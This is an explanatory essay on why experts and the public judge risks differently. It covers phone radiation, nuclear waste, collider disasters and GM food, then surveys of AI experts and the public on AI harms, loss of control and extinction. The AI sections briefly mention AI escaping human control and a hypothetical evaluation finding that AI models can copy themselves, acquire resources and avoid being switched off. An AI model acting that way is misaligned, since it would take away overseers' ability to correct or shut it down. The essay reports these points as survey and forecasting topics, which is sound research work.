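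On 17 September 2026 the department asked the public and experts for evidence on the subject (HHS (2026)). It also invited stories from people who believe devices have harmed them. Kenneth Foster, a bioengineer at the University of Pennsylvania, told Pappas that a health agency would normally conduct a systematic review instead. Personal stories can't show whether a phone caused a tumour or the person would have had it anyway.

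### How firmly this counts as a false alarm

The warning that phones would cause a wave of brain cancer was a false alarm. People have used mobile phones widely for more than 25 years, and neither large cohort studies nor cancer registries show such a wave. This conclusion also rests on physics, which had given good reason to expect it.

A small risk is harder to exclude. The upper end of the WHO-commissioned estimate is a 13 percent increase in glioma. About 6 in 100,000 people develop a glioma each year, so if nearly everyone used a phone, an increase that large would add fewer than one case per 100,000 people. That would still be more than 2,000 extra cases a year in a country with the population of the United States. The best estimate is close to zero, and the better studies point to a slight decrease, but nobody has shown that the increase is exactly zero.

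Specialists also disagreed more than is usually said. Hardell's group, the NTP's expert panel and Mevissen's team all thought there was real evidence of harm, and IARC's panel thought harm was possible. Most other specialists disagreed, and so far the evidence from studies of people has supported the majority.

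## Why did experts and the public differ, and when does expert reassurance deserve trust?

The public fears some sources of radiation more than experts do and others less, so a general fear of radiation doesn't seem to explain why people worried about reactors and mobile phones more than experts did. Slovic (2012), in *The perception gap*, reports that Americans consistently rate nuclear power and nuclear waste as high risks, and medical X-rays and radon, a natural radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, as much lower ones. Most radiation experts rate nuclear power and waste as less risky than the public does, and X-rays and radon as more risky.

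*Radiation risk perception* (2014) found much the same pattern among 332 experts and 1,020 lay people. In an American poll of March 1990, reprinted in *Comparing perceptions of risk*, 66 percent called hazardous waste sites a very serious problem, but only 17 percent said the same of radon. Science advisers to the EPA included radon, but not waste sites, on their list of priority health risks. Any explanation of the gap therefore has to cover the hazards that worry experts more than the public, as well as those that worry them less.

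### Definitions, benefits, trust and knowledge

Different ideas of risk explain this pattern fairly well. If risk means annual deaths, as it did for the experts in *Rating the Risks*, X-rays and radon rank above nuclear waste because they reach far more people in an ordinary year. Nuclear waste ranks higher if dread also counts as part of risk. Slovic argued in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* that whoever controls the definition of risk determines which solution looks rational.

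Slovic also thinks people accept a risk more readily when they benefit from it and trust whoever manages it. A patient gets a diagnosis from an X-ray, usually from a doctor she trusts. Someone who lives near a nuclear waste site may get nothing from it, and the government's record gives them reason for suspicion. *Perceived risk, trust, and the politics of nuclear waste* (Slovic, Flynn and Layman, 1991) traced part of the distrust to the mishandling of waste at American weapons plants. Radon fits this explanation less well, because it benefits nobody and nobody manages it. Perhaps people worry less about it because it is natural and nobody is to blame.

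A survey in Colorado and New Mexico tested several of these explanations together. Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues, in *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, questioned 1,098 members of the public in 1990, along with scientists, state legislators, members of business associations and members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group. They included a short quiz on radiation, which asked, for instance, whether the human body can repair tissue that radiation has damaged. (It can.)

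| Group | Average quiz score (out of 3) | Saw "extreme" or "a lot of" risk in transporting nuclear waste | Trust in nuclear plants' spokespeople (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 0.87 | 65% | 3.9 |
| Sierra Club members | 1.35 | 71% | 2.4 |
| State legislators | 1.41 | 27% | 3.8 |
| Business association members | 1.46 | 37% | 4.1 |
| Scientists | 2.27 | 28% | 3.8 |

Within every group, people who did better on the quiz tended to see less risk in nuclear waste, so knowledge probably matters somewhat. But it can't explain most of the differences between the groups. Sierra Club members knew more about radiation than the general public, yet they were slightly more worried. The legislators knew barely more than the Sierra Club members but were as calm as the scientists, although only 98 legislators replied.

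Trust in the industry doesn't explain the scientists' calm either, because they trusted nuclear plants' spokespeople no more than the public did. Members of the public who trusted the spokespeople more saw less risk, but that association disappeared once Jenkins-Smith and colleagues accounted for people's other beliefs. According to *The Effects of Epistemic Trust and Social Trust on Public Acceptance*, the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg suggested that people may trust a technology's managers and still doubt that scientists know enough about it.

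Values had some effect on how people judged the risk. Members of the public who thought it wrong to impose a risk on people without their consent saw more danger in the waste, regardless of how much they knew about radiation. Rothman and Lichter (1987), in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*, had argued that some elite groups' worry about nuclear power was partly a substitute for criticism of American society. In the Colorado and New Mexico survey, left-right ideology had a separate effect only among the legislators.

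The best predictors in every group were whether people thought existing technology could manage the waste and whether they thought the only solution was to stop producing it. Those beliefs are so close to a judgment of risk that they don't explain much.

Lay people sometimes know things that experts don't. After Chernobyl, scientists tried to predict how long contamination would affect sheep farms in northwest England. According to Schmid (2016), the farmers made better predictions because they knew how their sheep grazed and remembered earlier incidents at a nearby nuclear plant, while the scientists concentrated on the soil.

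### Scientists' fields and employers

Scientists also disagreed with each other about nuclear waste. Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and Scientific Expertise*, analysed the answers of 1,011 scientists and engineers, apparently from the same survey. Life scientists saw greater risks in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. The life scientists also saw more environmental risk in general and strongly opposed imposing risks on people who had not consented.

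It isn't obvious which of these groups were the experts. An engineer may know more about how a waste container could fail, and a biologist may know more about what leaked material would do to living tissue. The life scientists' answers probably reflected their values as well as their knowledge, and the engineers' answers may have too.

Whatever their field, scientists who worked for universities or for state and local governments also tended to see more risk than business consultants and those at federal organisations or private research laboratories. Jobs may change people's opinions, or people may choose jobs that suit their existing opinions. The survey can't separate these explanations, but either would make an industry panel sound calmer than a university panel.

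Some researchers have recruited their experts from such places. *Decidedly Different* (Flynn, Slovic and Mertz, 1993) compared the public with people at an American Nuclear Society meeting and found very different opinions about a waste repository. People who attend these meetings know a lot about the subject, but few of them are likely to have concluded that the technology is too dangerous to use.

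### Are experts more accurate?

*Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed the nine studies that had compared experts with lay people, and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public or more accurately.

Their first criticism was that researchers had not matched the groups. Age, sex, education and income all correlate with people's ratings of risk, and experts differ from the public on most of them. *Aviation Risk Perception* (Thomson, Önkal and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of a study of the millennium bug, the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000. Among the experts, 93 percent were men and 88 percent were highly educated, compared with 63 percent and 41 percent of the lay people. A difference in the two groups' ratings might therefore have little to do with knowledge of computers. The legislators in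 Colorado and New Mexico suggest the same problem, since they were calm and held high positions but did not know much about radiation.

Rowe and Wright also objected that "expert" was often just a job description. Most researchers had never checked whether their experts judged risks correctly. *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2002) reports that only one earlier study had done so, using 15 experts from assorted fields. The paper's own test compared insurance underwriters with students. The underwriters did only modestly better, and both groups were quite good at ranking causes of death by likelihood.

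The review undermines the assumptions that expertise causes the gap between experts and the public and that the experts must be right. It doesn't show that the gap is imaginary. Pew's 51-point difference over GM food is too large to dismiss, and later studies of radiation included hundreds of experts.

Thomson and colleagues then tried to meet these criticisms by comparing 36 experienced Turkish helicopter pilots with 28 trainees, all of them men with the same schooling. Both groups rated the risk of 13 kinds of incident, such as bird strikes and loss of power. The experienced pilots rated five of them significantly lower than the trainees did, and their ratings overall matched the real frequencies better.

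These pilots had unusually good opportunities to learn. Investigators examine every accident and send a report to every unit, where the pilots discuss it. Thomson and colleagues cite Bolger and Wright's theory that professionals judge well when a question resembles their daily work and they get accurate feedback on their answers. When both are missing, there is no reason to expect a professional to do better than a beginner.

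### One in a billion

Nobody could learn from a disaster that ended the world, so experts have to rely on calculation. Before physicists began smashing gold nuclei together at a collider in Brookhaven, New York, some people feared that the collisions would create "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert the whole Earth into more of the same. An influential safety analysis put the probability of such a disaster below 2 in a billion for each year of operation. The estimate was based on the survival of the stars, even though cosmic rays have caused similar collisions in space throughout history.

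Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that such a figure is the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. The actual probability has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

The collider analysis took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake was about 0.3 percent. Nobody knows how likely a disaster would be if the argument was flawed, but suppose the chance was one in a thousand. The second part of the formula then comes to 3 in a million, which is 1,500 times the published limit. Even if the chance of disaster was only one in a million, the result would be 3 in a billion, still above the limit.

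The analysis had a flaw. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. When they corrected for it, they got a risk below one in a trillion a year, so the analysis's conclusion still held.

Ord and colleagues argue that when a risk estimate is almost zero, a flawed argument is more likely to have underestimated the risk than overestimated it, because practically any other value is higher. They also explain why this doesn't give us a reason to avoid dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. There is no plausible way for a pencil to do it, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause the disaster.

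Ord and colleagues give a convincing reason to distrust the figure of 2 in a billion. Their argument is much less useful for estimating the real risk, because that depends mostly on the chance of disaster if the safety argument fails, and they admit that we have very little idea what that chance is.

Several independent arguments are more reassuring than one very precise argument. Physicists gave three for why black holes made at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva would not be dangerous. Tiny black holes should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, so the Earth would already have trapped the ones that cosmic rays make, and the Earth is still here. If that was wrong too, dangerous black holes would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. All three arguments would have to fail for the collider to be dangerous in this way.

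Some physicists gave the press a much worse argument. Nima Arkani-Hamed told the *New York Times* there was a minuscule probability that the collider "might make dragons that might eat us up". *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) calls this fallacious, because the critics were worried about specific ways the collider could cause a disaster, not about the tiny chance of almost anything happening under quantum mechanics. A tobacco company could use the same argument to dismiss the risk of cancer from cigarettes.

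### "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen"

Anders Sandberg's blog post *Don't Worry* describes a 1940 *Scientific American* article of the same title about nuclear chain reactions. Newspapers had reported fears that uranium experiments at Columbia University might blow up New York. French physicists had found that when a uranium atom split, it released neutrons that split a few more atoms, but most of these neutrons moved too fast to split others, so the reaction soon died out. The French team warned that this might happen only in its own experiment. According to the article, most scientists thought the reaction would very likely die out in general.

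They were wrong. Within three years, physicists in Chicago sustained a chain reaction by using graphite to slow the neutrons. For the atomic bomb, engineers used varieties of uranium and plutonium that fast neutrons can split. The French measurements were fine, but they didn't apply to the conditions that other people later created deliberately.

This is a journalist's account of what physicists thought, so it can't show how many of them were confident. The physicists were right that the samples at Columbia would not destroy New York, but they were wrong to infer from the safety of that experiment that "it can't happen".

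Physicists have also made mistakes when they knew the stakes were high. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one kind of lithium. The fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of the crew.

### When reassurance carries weight

Expert reassurance is most reliable when many people have lived with a technology long enough for harm to appear, under conditions similar to those expected in the future. Someone also has to measure the outcome, because experts can't learn from harm that nobody records. At least some of those measuring it should be independent of the industry. Specialists in different disciplines should also agree, since one group can miss what another would notice.

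The four technologies meet these conditions to very different degrees. Nuclear power has two rows because the evidence on ordinary years is much better than the evidence on the worst accidents.

| Reassurance | Long exposure | Measured outcomes | Independence | Agreement across disciplines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors kill few people in a typical year | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Mostly |
| The worst reactor accidents are extremely unlikely | Too short | No | Partly | No |
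| GM food on sale is safe to eat | Yes | Yes, for large harms | Partly | Mostly |
| Self-replicating nanomachines can't run wild | None | None | Partly | No |
| Phones don't cause brain cancer | Yes | Yes, for large harms | Mostly | Mostly |

The evidence that phones are safe is strong because physics, epidemiology and cancer registries all support it, although some animal researchers disagree. Companies did much of the safety testing on GM food, but the National Academies committee also used national health statistics that no seed company controlled. Rasmussen's estimate for the worst reactor accidents came from a study commissioned by an agency that promoted nuclear power.

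It's easy to choose conditions that fit cases whose outcomes we already know, so these conditions need testing on other technologies. A technology can also fail them without being dangerous, as nanomachines fail most of them and have harmed nobody. When a technology has no track record, experts' reassurances and warnings are only as good as the arguments behind them.

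## Do AI experts judge AI safer than the public does?

AI experts are much more optimistic than the public about AI's effects on jobs, the economy and the country. But experts give higher probabilities than the public does to AI causing a deadly or very expensive disaster. The two groups give similar probabilities to AI causing human extinction, though these answers change so much with the wording of the question that it is hard to say who is more worried.

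### Everyday benefits and harms

In 2024, Pew Research Center, whose earlier survey found the 51-point gap over GM food, surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, whom it found by listing authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 56 percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public. Fifteen percent of the experts were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 51 percent of the public.

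The gap is much smaller for some harms than for others. The public was far more worried about losing jobs (56 percent were extremely or very concerned, against 25 percent of experts) and about people losing touch with each other (57 against 37 percent). But 70 percent of experts were highly concerned about AI giving people inaccurate information, slightly more than the public's 66 percent, and 55 percent of each group worried about biased decisions. Experts were nearly twice as likely as the public to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers.

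The experts' optimism didn't extend to the people in charge of AI. Most experts and most of the public worried more about the government regulating AI too little than too much. Sixty percent of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of experts at companies. Similarly, scientists in 1990 saw less risk in nuclear waste than the public did, but trusted the industry's spokespeople no more than the public did.

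Most of the AI experts were men, which could exaggerate the gap between experts and the public. Among the experts, 63 percent of the men expected a positive effect, compared with 36 percent of the women. If half the experts had been women, the overall figure would have been about 50 percent instead of 56. Even 50 percent is almost three times the public's figure, so sex explains little of the difference.

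A more recent survey found a smaller gap. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly puts questions about AI to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. It asks the same questions of members of the public and of superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts who may not know much about AI. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026, 57.5 percent of experts, 69.8 percent of superforecasters and 42.0 percent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years.

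The experts' answer is almost the same as the one McClain and colleagues got, but the public's is 25 points higher, so the gap between them shrinks from 39 points to about 15. Americans may have become more positive about AI between 2024 and 2026. People who answer questions for a forecasting project may also like technology more than a random sample of adults does.

### AI that people can't control

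A German survey, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025), covered more alarming possibilities. It presented 71 short scenarios about what AI might do within ten years and adapted the rating method that Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein had used for nuclear power. Each of 119 academic AI experts and about 1,100 members of the German public rated a random 15 scenarios for likelihood, risk, usefulness and overall value. The six-point ratings were converted to scores from −100 to +100.

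| In ten years, AI... | Likelihood, experts | Likelihood, public | Risk, experts | Risk, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | 31 | 42 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 18 | 44 | 57 |
| considers humans as a threat | −47 | −12 | 23 | 39 |
| divides society | 44 | 42 | 58 | 47 |
| knows everything about me | 35 | 44 | 74 | 61 |

Compared with the experts, the public thought AI was much more likely to escape human control or destroy humanity. The experts saw more risk than the public did in AI that divides society or knows everything about them. Averaged over all 71 scenarios, the experts' risk score was 19 and the public's was 35.

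These scores are hard to interpret. Both groups rated AI that knows everything about them as riskier than AI that destroys humanity. Hardly anyone can think losing their privacy is worse than everyone dying, so people presumably gave low risk scores to outcomes they thought unlikely. The likelihood scale is also too crude for rare disasters. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 3 percent and someone who puts it at one in a million would probably both tick the lowest of the six boxes. The public's average of −20 corresponds to the third box, which people might also tick because they have no idea.

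The expert score for each scenario also comes from only about 25 people, because each expert rated just 15 of the 71 scenarios.

### A disaster before 2050

In May and June 2026, LEAP's organisers asked how likely AI was to cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did at least $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert put the probability at 62 percent and the median superforecaster at 70 percent, but the public put it at 35 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

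Fifty deaths is a low threshold, since a single plane crash can kill more. The forecasters most often expected the cause to be AI errors in critical infrastructure or a cyberattack, followed by military systems. An expert can therefore think such an event is likely without expecting anything close to the end of civilisation.

The institute asked separately about an AI catastrophe, which it defined as an event caused by AI in which more than 10 percent of the people alive die within five years. That would be more than 800 million people. It asked for forecasts in two different futures. If progress is slow, AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant to human workers. If progress is rapid, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert's answers were:

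| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2050 | Catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If progress is rapid, the median expert sees a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, so AI accounts for most of the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary doesn't include a forecast from the public for a catastrophe of this size. The public might give a lower probability than experts do, as it did for the smaller disaster, but we can't assume so.

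Combining the two rows into one overall probability requires knowing how likely rapid progress is. LEAP panellists predicted that 23 percent of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled the rapid scenario. An early LEAP report appeared to present this figure as the probability of rapid progress, and the Forecasting Research Institute reworded it after critics objected, according to a discussion of the institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025). The predicted share is not the probability of rapid progress, because nearly the whole panel would choose the rapid scenario if progress were obviously rapid.

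### How optimists can expect a disaster

The experts expect more good from AI than the public does, and also more disasters. The pattern is even clearer among superforecasters, who were the most likely of the three groups to expect a positive effect overall and also gave the highest probability of a disaster. These opinions are compatible, since a technology can help most people for decades and still kill thousands in one accident.

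In the German survey, members of the public who saw more risk in AI usually saw much less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64. Among experts the correlation was only −0.30, so they more often thought AI both useful and risky. Brauner and colleagues also estimated that perceived benefit affected the public's overall opinion of AI about twice as much as perceived risk did, and experts' opinion about three times as much. Experts could therefore be more favourable to AI than the public even if both groups saw the same risk.

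Another explanation, suggested by the LEAP forecasts, is that experts expect more powerful AI than the public does. The panel rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the average was 8.06 for experts and 7.25 for the public. Experts also expected that by 2030 AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, with an 80 percent success rate. The public expected this in 2037. Someone who expects weaker AI has reason to expect both smaller benefits and fewer disasters.

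That explanation doesn't fit the German survey, in which the public thought it more likely than the experts did that AI would be more intelligent than humans within ten years. The surveys took place at different times and in different countries, and the German one recorded quick reactions to short phrases. LEAP's numerical forecasts are probably better evidence of what people expect, but one survey isn't enough to be sure.

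### The chance of extinction

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent several months making forecasts and trying to persuade each other. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates recruited online.

At the end of the tournament, the median AI expert estimated a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The public's median was 2 percent and the superforecasters' was 0.38 percent. In the podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, joked that the institute could have "just asked random people on the internet".

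Before the debates, the AI experts' estimate was 6 percent. That may be the fairer figure to compare with the public's 2 percent, because the public didn't take part in the debates. By either figure, the experts were somewhat more worried than the public and much more worried than the superforecasters.

AI Impacts, a research project, has run larger surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. In 2022 it asked them to suppose that AI would one day match humans at essentially everything, and to estimate the chance that the long-run result would be "extremely bad", such as human extinction. The median answer was 5 percent. This isn't directly comparable with the tournament's figure, because respondents had to assume that such AI would exist and could count outcomes other than extinction.

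Superforecasters also more than quadrupled their probability of extinction by 2100, to 1 percent, when they assumed that AI would reach roughly human-level general intelligence by 2070. Their low estimates in 2022 therefore partly reflected doubt that such AI would arrive soon. They have since become less doubtful. In 2026, superforecasters and experts predicted when the LEAP panel would agree that AI could outperform excellent professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming the panel ever agreed. The median date was 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts.

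### Two percent or one in 30 million

The institute then questioned the same college graduates again using a different method. It showed them a list of unlikely events with their probabilities, including a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn will become US president. It then asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X" for each risk.

The median probability of extinction caused by AI fell from 2 percent to 1 in 30 million, and the median for extinction from any cause fell from 5 percent to 1 in 15 million. Both medians fell by a factor of more than half a million, although the same people were answering and nothing about AI had changed.

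This makes the comparison between experts and the public on extinction very uncertain. AI experts were one and a half times as worried as the public if the public's answer is 2 percent, but 900,000 times as worried if it is 1 in 30 million.

Neither of the public's answers clearly shows what people believe. Someone asked for a percentage may pick a small whole number, such as 1 or 2, to mean "unlikely". But a list of tiny probabilities can pull answers down. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when the researchers removed the lowest examples from the list, several people gave the lowest number that remained. They may have meant that the risk was as small as possible, without having a particular number in mind.

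As of that 2024 interview, the institute had not tried the odds format on experts or superforecasters. They might be harder to sway, because they think about probabilities more often and many already had an opinion on this one. But even if the format lowered the experts' estimate only a thousandfold, much less than it lowered the public's, their 3 percent would become about 1 in 33,000. The tournament's background material may also have influenced them, because four of the seven earlier estimates of AI risk it listed were 5 percent.

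Wording affects AI researchers' answers too. *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk* points out that in a 2023 survey, their median date for AI matching humans on all tasks was 2047, but for AI being able to automate all human labour it was 2116. Jobs consist of tasks, so the 69-year difference is hard to justify.

Asking experts about risks one at a time may also raise the total risk their answers imply. *Prioritizing Risks from AI* asked experts about 24 risks, and they gave 18 of them a more than 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if nothing changes. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one such outcome would be above 85 percent. The median answers from LEAP's experts imply only about a 16 percent chance, by 2031, of an AI event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion. The risks are not independent, and the first study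 also counted other kinds of harm as catastrophic, but the gap is so large that the way researchers asked probably made a difference.

### What people mean by "concerned"

Pollsters more often ask the public how concerned they are than how likely they think a disaster is. A father can be very concerned about his daughter's flight while believing the chance of a crash is less than one in a million, because his concern also reflects how bad a crash would be and how much he loves her. The 51 percent of Americans who told McClain and colleagues that they were more concerned than excited about AI may have been thinking of their jobs or of fake videos, so we can't tell from their answer whether they expect AI to kill anyone.

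Karger also describes an example of the reverse, in which a journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. By Karger's account, she replied that she had to be an optimist, and then suggested about 15 percent. She thought this was a reassuring answer, but it is five times the median of the tournament's AI experts.

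Polls that ask about likelihood in words also give very different impressions, depending on the question and on which result is reported. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 44 percent of Americans thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would cause the end of the human race, with no time limit. The same year, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans how likely this was within set periods, and 66 percent answered "not at all likely" for the next ten years and 46 percent for the next 50. When it asked people to choose the most likely cause of extinction from a list, 42 percent chose nuclear war and only 4 percent chose AI.

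### Who counts as an AI expert

Each survey defined experts differently. McClain and colleagues included people who had presented work on AI and business, policy or ethics. Brauner and colleagues recruited partly through their own academic contacts, whom they asked to forward the invitation. Of their 119 experts, 11 reported only basic knowledge of AI and 9 called themselves recognised authorities. LEAP includes economists. AI Impacts surveyed people who had published research at the main technical conferences, but knowing how to build AI doesn't necessarily make someone good at predicting its effects on society.

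Many experts also ignore surveys. About 17 percent of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2022 responded. Half of the respondents gave a probability of 5 percent or more for an extremely bad outcome, but they were only about one in twelve of the researchers contacted. Those who didn't respond might be less worried, if worried people are keener to answer questions about disaster, or they might be more worried. Brauner and colleagues wrote to about 450 researchers, and 139 got past the first page of the survey.

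The people who joined the 2022 tournament were probably more worried than most. Of its experts, 42 percent had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Many members of that movement consider AI a serious threat to humanity's survival. About half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. People rarely choose to work on existential risks unless they already think the risk is substantial. Among 59 people at a summit for those who do this work, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25 percent.

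Selection also works in the opposite direction. Like the American Nuclear Society meeting where researchers once recruited nuclear experts, the conferences that McClain and colleagues used probably attracted mostly people who think well of the technology. But few people became reactor engineers because they thought reactors might cause human extinction, whereas AI has attracted both enthusiasts and people who want to prevent a disaster, and some of its best-known scientists have publicly warned of extinction. How worried AI experts appear in a survey can therefore depend on where researchers recruit them.

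### Disagreement among the experts

The experts differ from each other far more than their median differs from the public's. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that differences between experts account for about half of the total variation in their forecasts on LEAP's questions, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the rest. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median forecast for extinction by 2100 was 3 percent, but most of their answers ranged from about one in a thousand to near certainty.

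The Forecasting Research Institute later tried to find out why by having 22 people who disagreed about AI work through their disagreements. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 percent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. Karger thinks they came to understand each other's arguments well, but they barely changed their minds.

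Both groups expected AI to become powerful. The sceptics gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 it would exceed human performance in at least 95 percent of economically important fields, and the worried group gave 88 percent. They also gave similar chances of a very bad outcome within the next 1,000 years, with the sceptics at 30 percent and the worried group at 40 percent. Such outcomes included human extinction, and the loss of at least half the population together with a large fall in wellbeing. Much of the groups' disagreement was about how soon a disaster might happen.

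The institute also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two groups closer. The most useful one was expected to close only about one percentage point of the roughly 25-point gap. The sceptics would raise their estimate tenfold, from 0.1 percent to 1 percent, if an independent evaluator concluded that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off, but they thought there was only about a 1 percent chance of this by 2030.

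### The gap on each question

The public is clearly less enthusiastic about AI than experts are. But experts gave a higher probability than the public did on LEAP's question about a disaster by 2050. That question is the best test of which group expects more serious harm, because both groups gave a probability for the same well-defined event. For extinction, which group is more worried varies by survey, and the size of the gap depends almost entirely on how the question is worded.

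| Question | Experts | Public | Who is more worried | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI have a positive effect on the US over 20 years? (2024) | 56% yes | 17% yes | Public | McClain and colleagues |
| The same question in 2026 | 57.5% yes | 42.0% yes | Public | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Are you highly concerned about AI and job loss? | 25% yes | 56% yes | Public | McClain and colleagues |
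| Are you highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI? | 70% yes | 66% yes | About equal | McClain and colleagues |
| How likely is AI to escape human control within ten years? (−100 to +100) | −24 | +18 | Public | Brauner and colleagues |
| How likely is AI to destroy humanity within ten years? (−100 to +100) | −76 | −20 | Public | Brauner and colleagues |
| Will AI kill 50 people or cost $100 billion in one event by 2050? | 62% | 35% | Experts | Forecasting Research Institute |
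| Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? (as a percentage) | 3% | 2% | Experts, slightly | Rodriguez and Harris |
| Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? (as odds) | Not asked | 1 in 30 million | Unknown | Rodriguez and Harris |

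## Does advanced AI belong with these cases or with climate change?

Advanced AI resembles reactors and phone masts in several ways. People dread it, novelists and film-makers imagined it long before engineers could build it, and the disaster they imagined has never happened. But it is closer to climate change in that many of the people raising the alarm are specialists, including some who run leading AI companies, and several of them have grown more worried as the systems have improved.

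To judge which resemblance matters more, we need to know which features separate false alarms from real hazards. Phone radiation and climate change are a useful first comparison because researchers have studied both for decades and know roughly how each has turned out.

### How climate change differs from phone radiation

Scientists worried about climate change before most people had heard of it. In 1979 a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney told the US National Academy of Sciences that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would probably warm the Earth by 1.5 to 4.5°C. The alarm about mobile phones, by contrast, began outside science. In January 1993 David Reynard, a Florida widower, said on an American talk show that a mobile phone had caused his wife's fatal brain tumour, and most of the large studies came afterwards.

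As evidence accumulated, specialists became more worried about the climate and less worried about phones. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews the research for governments, wrote in 1995 that the balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence on the climate. By 2021 it called that influence unequivocal. IARC's panel could not dismiss a possible risk from phones in 2011, but the large cohort studies later made that risk look less likely.

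The exposure records for phones and climate change also differ. Billions of people have used phones for years at about the dose they will continue to receive. The Earth has so far warmed by somewhat less than 1.5°C and could warm by twice that, so the climate record covers only the milder part of what scientists expect.

Physics limits the possible harm from phones more tightly than the possible harm from climate change. A phone's photons can't break chemical bonds, and brain tumours are rare enough that even a noticeable increase would affect few people. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change now estimates that doubling carbon dioxide would cause 2.5 to 4°C of warming, but it can't exclude 5°C. Melting ice sheets and thawing permafrost could add damage that models capture poorly.

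Vividness may help explain why people feared nuclear reactors, but it doesn't distinguish the technologies the public feared more than experts did from climate change. People often suggest that the public fears vivid disasters and neglects slow, diffuse ones. That fits reactors and climate change, since a reactor accident is sudden and visible while climate change spreads its harm across continents and decades. But people also feared GM food and phones, whose harms, if any, would be slow and invisible.

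### Nuclear weapons, recombinant DNA and mirror life

Physicists knew about the danger of nuclear weapons long before the public did. Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In 1939 he helped write the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that uranium might be used to make extremely powerful bombs. Most people learned of the danger in August 1945, when two bombs killed more than 100,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

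The 1939 warning about atomic bombs had no record of past harm to support it, and H. G. Wells had already described "atomic bombs" in a 1914 novel that Szilard had read. Anyone who treated the lack of past harm and the fictional precedent as signs of a false alarm would have dismissed a correct warning.

Biologists gave the next warning and later withdrew most of it. It concerned recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms, a technique later used to produce GM crops. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked biologists everywhere to postpone some of these experiments, such as putting DNA from tumour viruses into bacteria, because they feared the bacteria would escape and infect people. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for experiments judged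 riskier.

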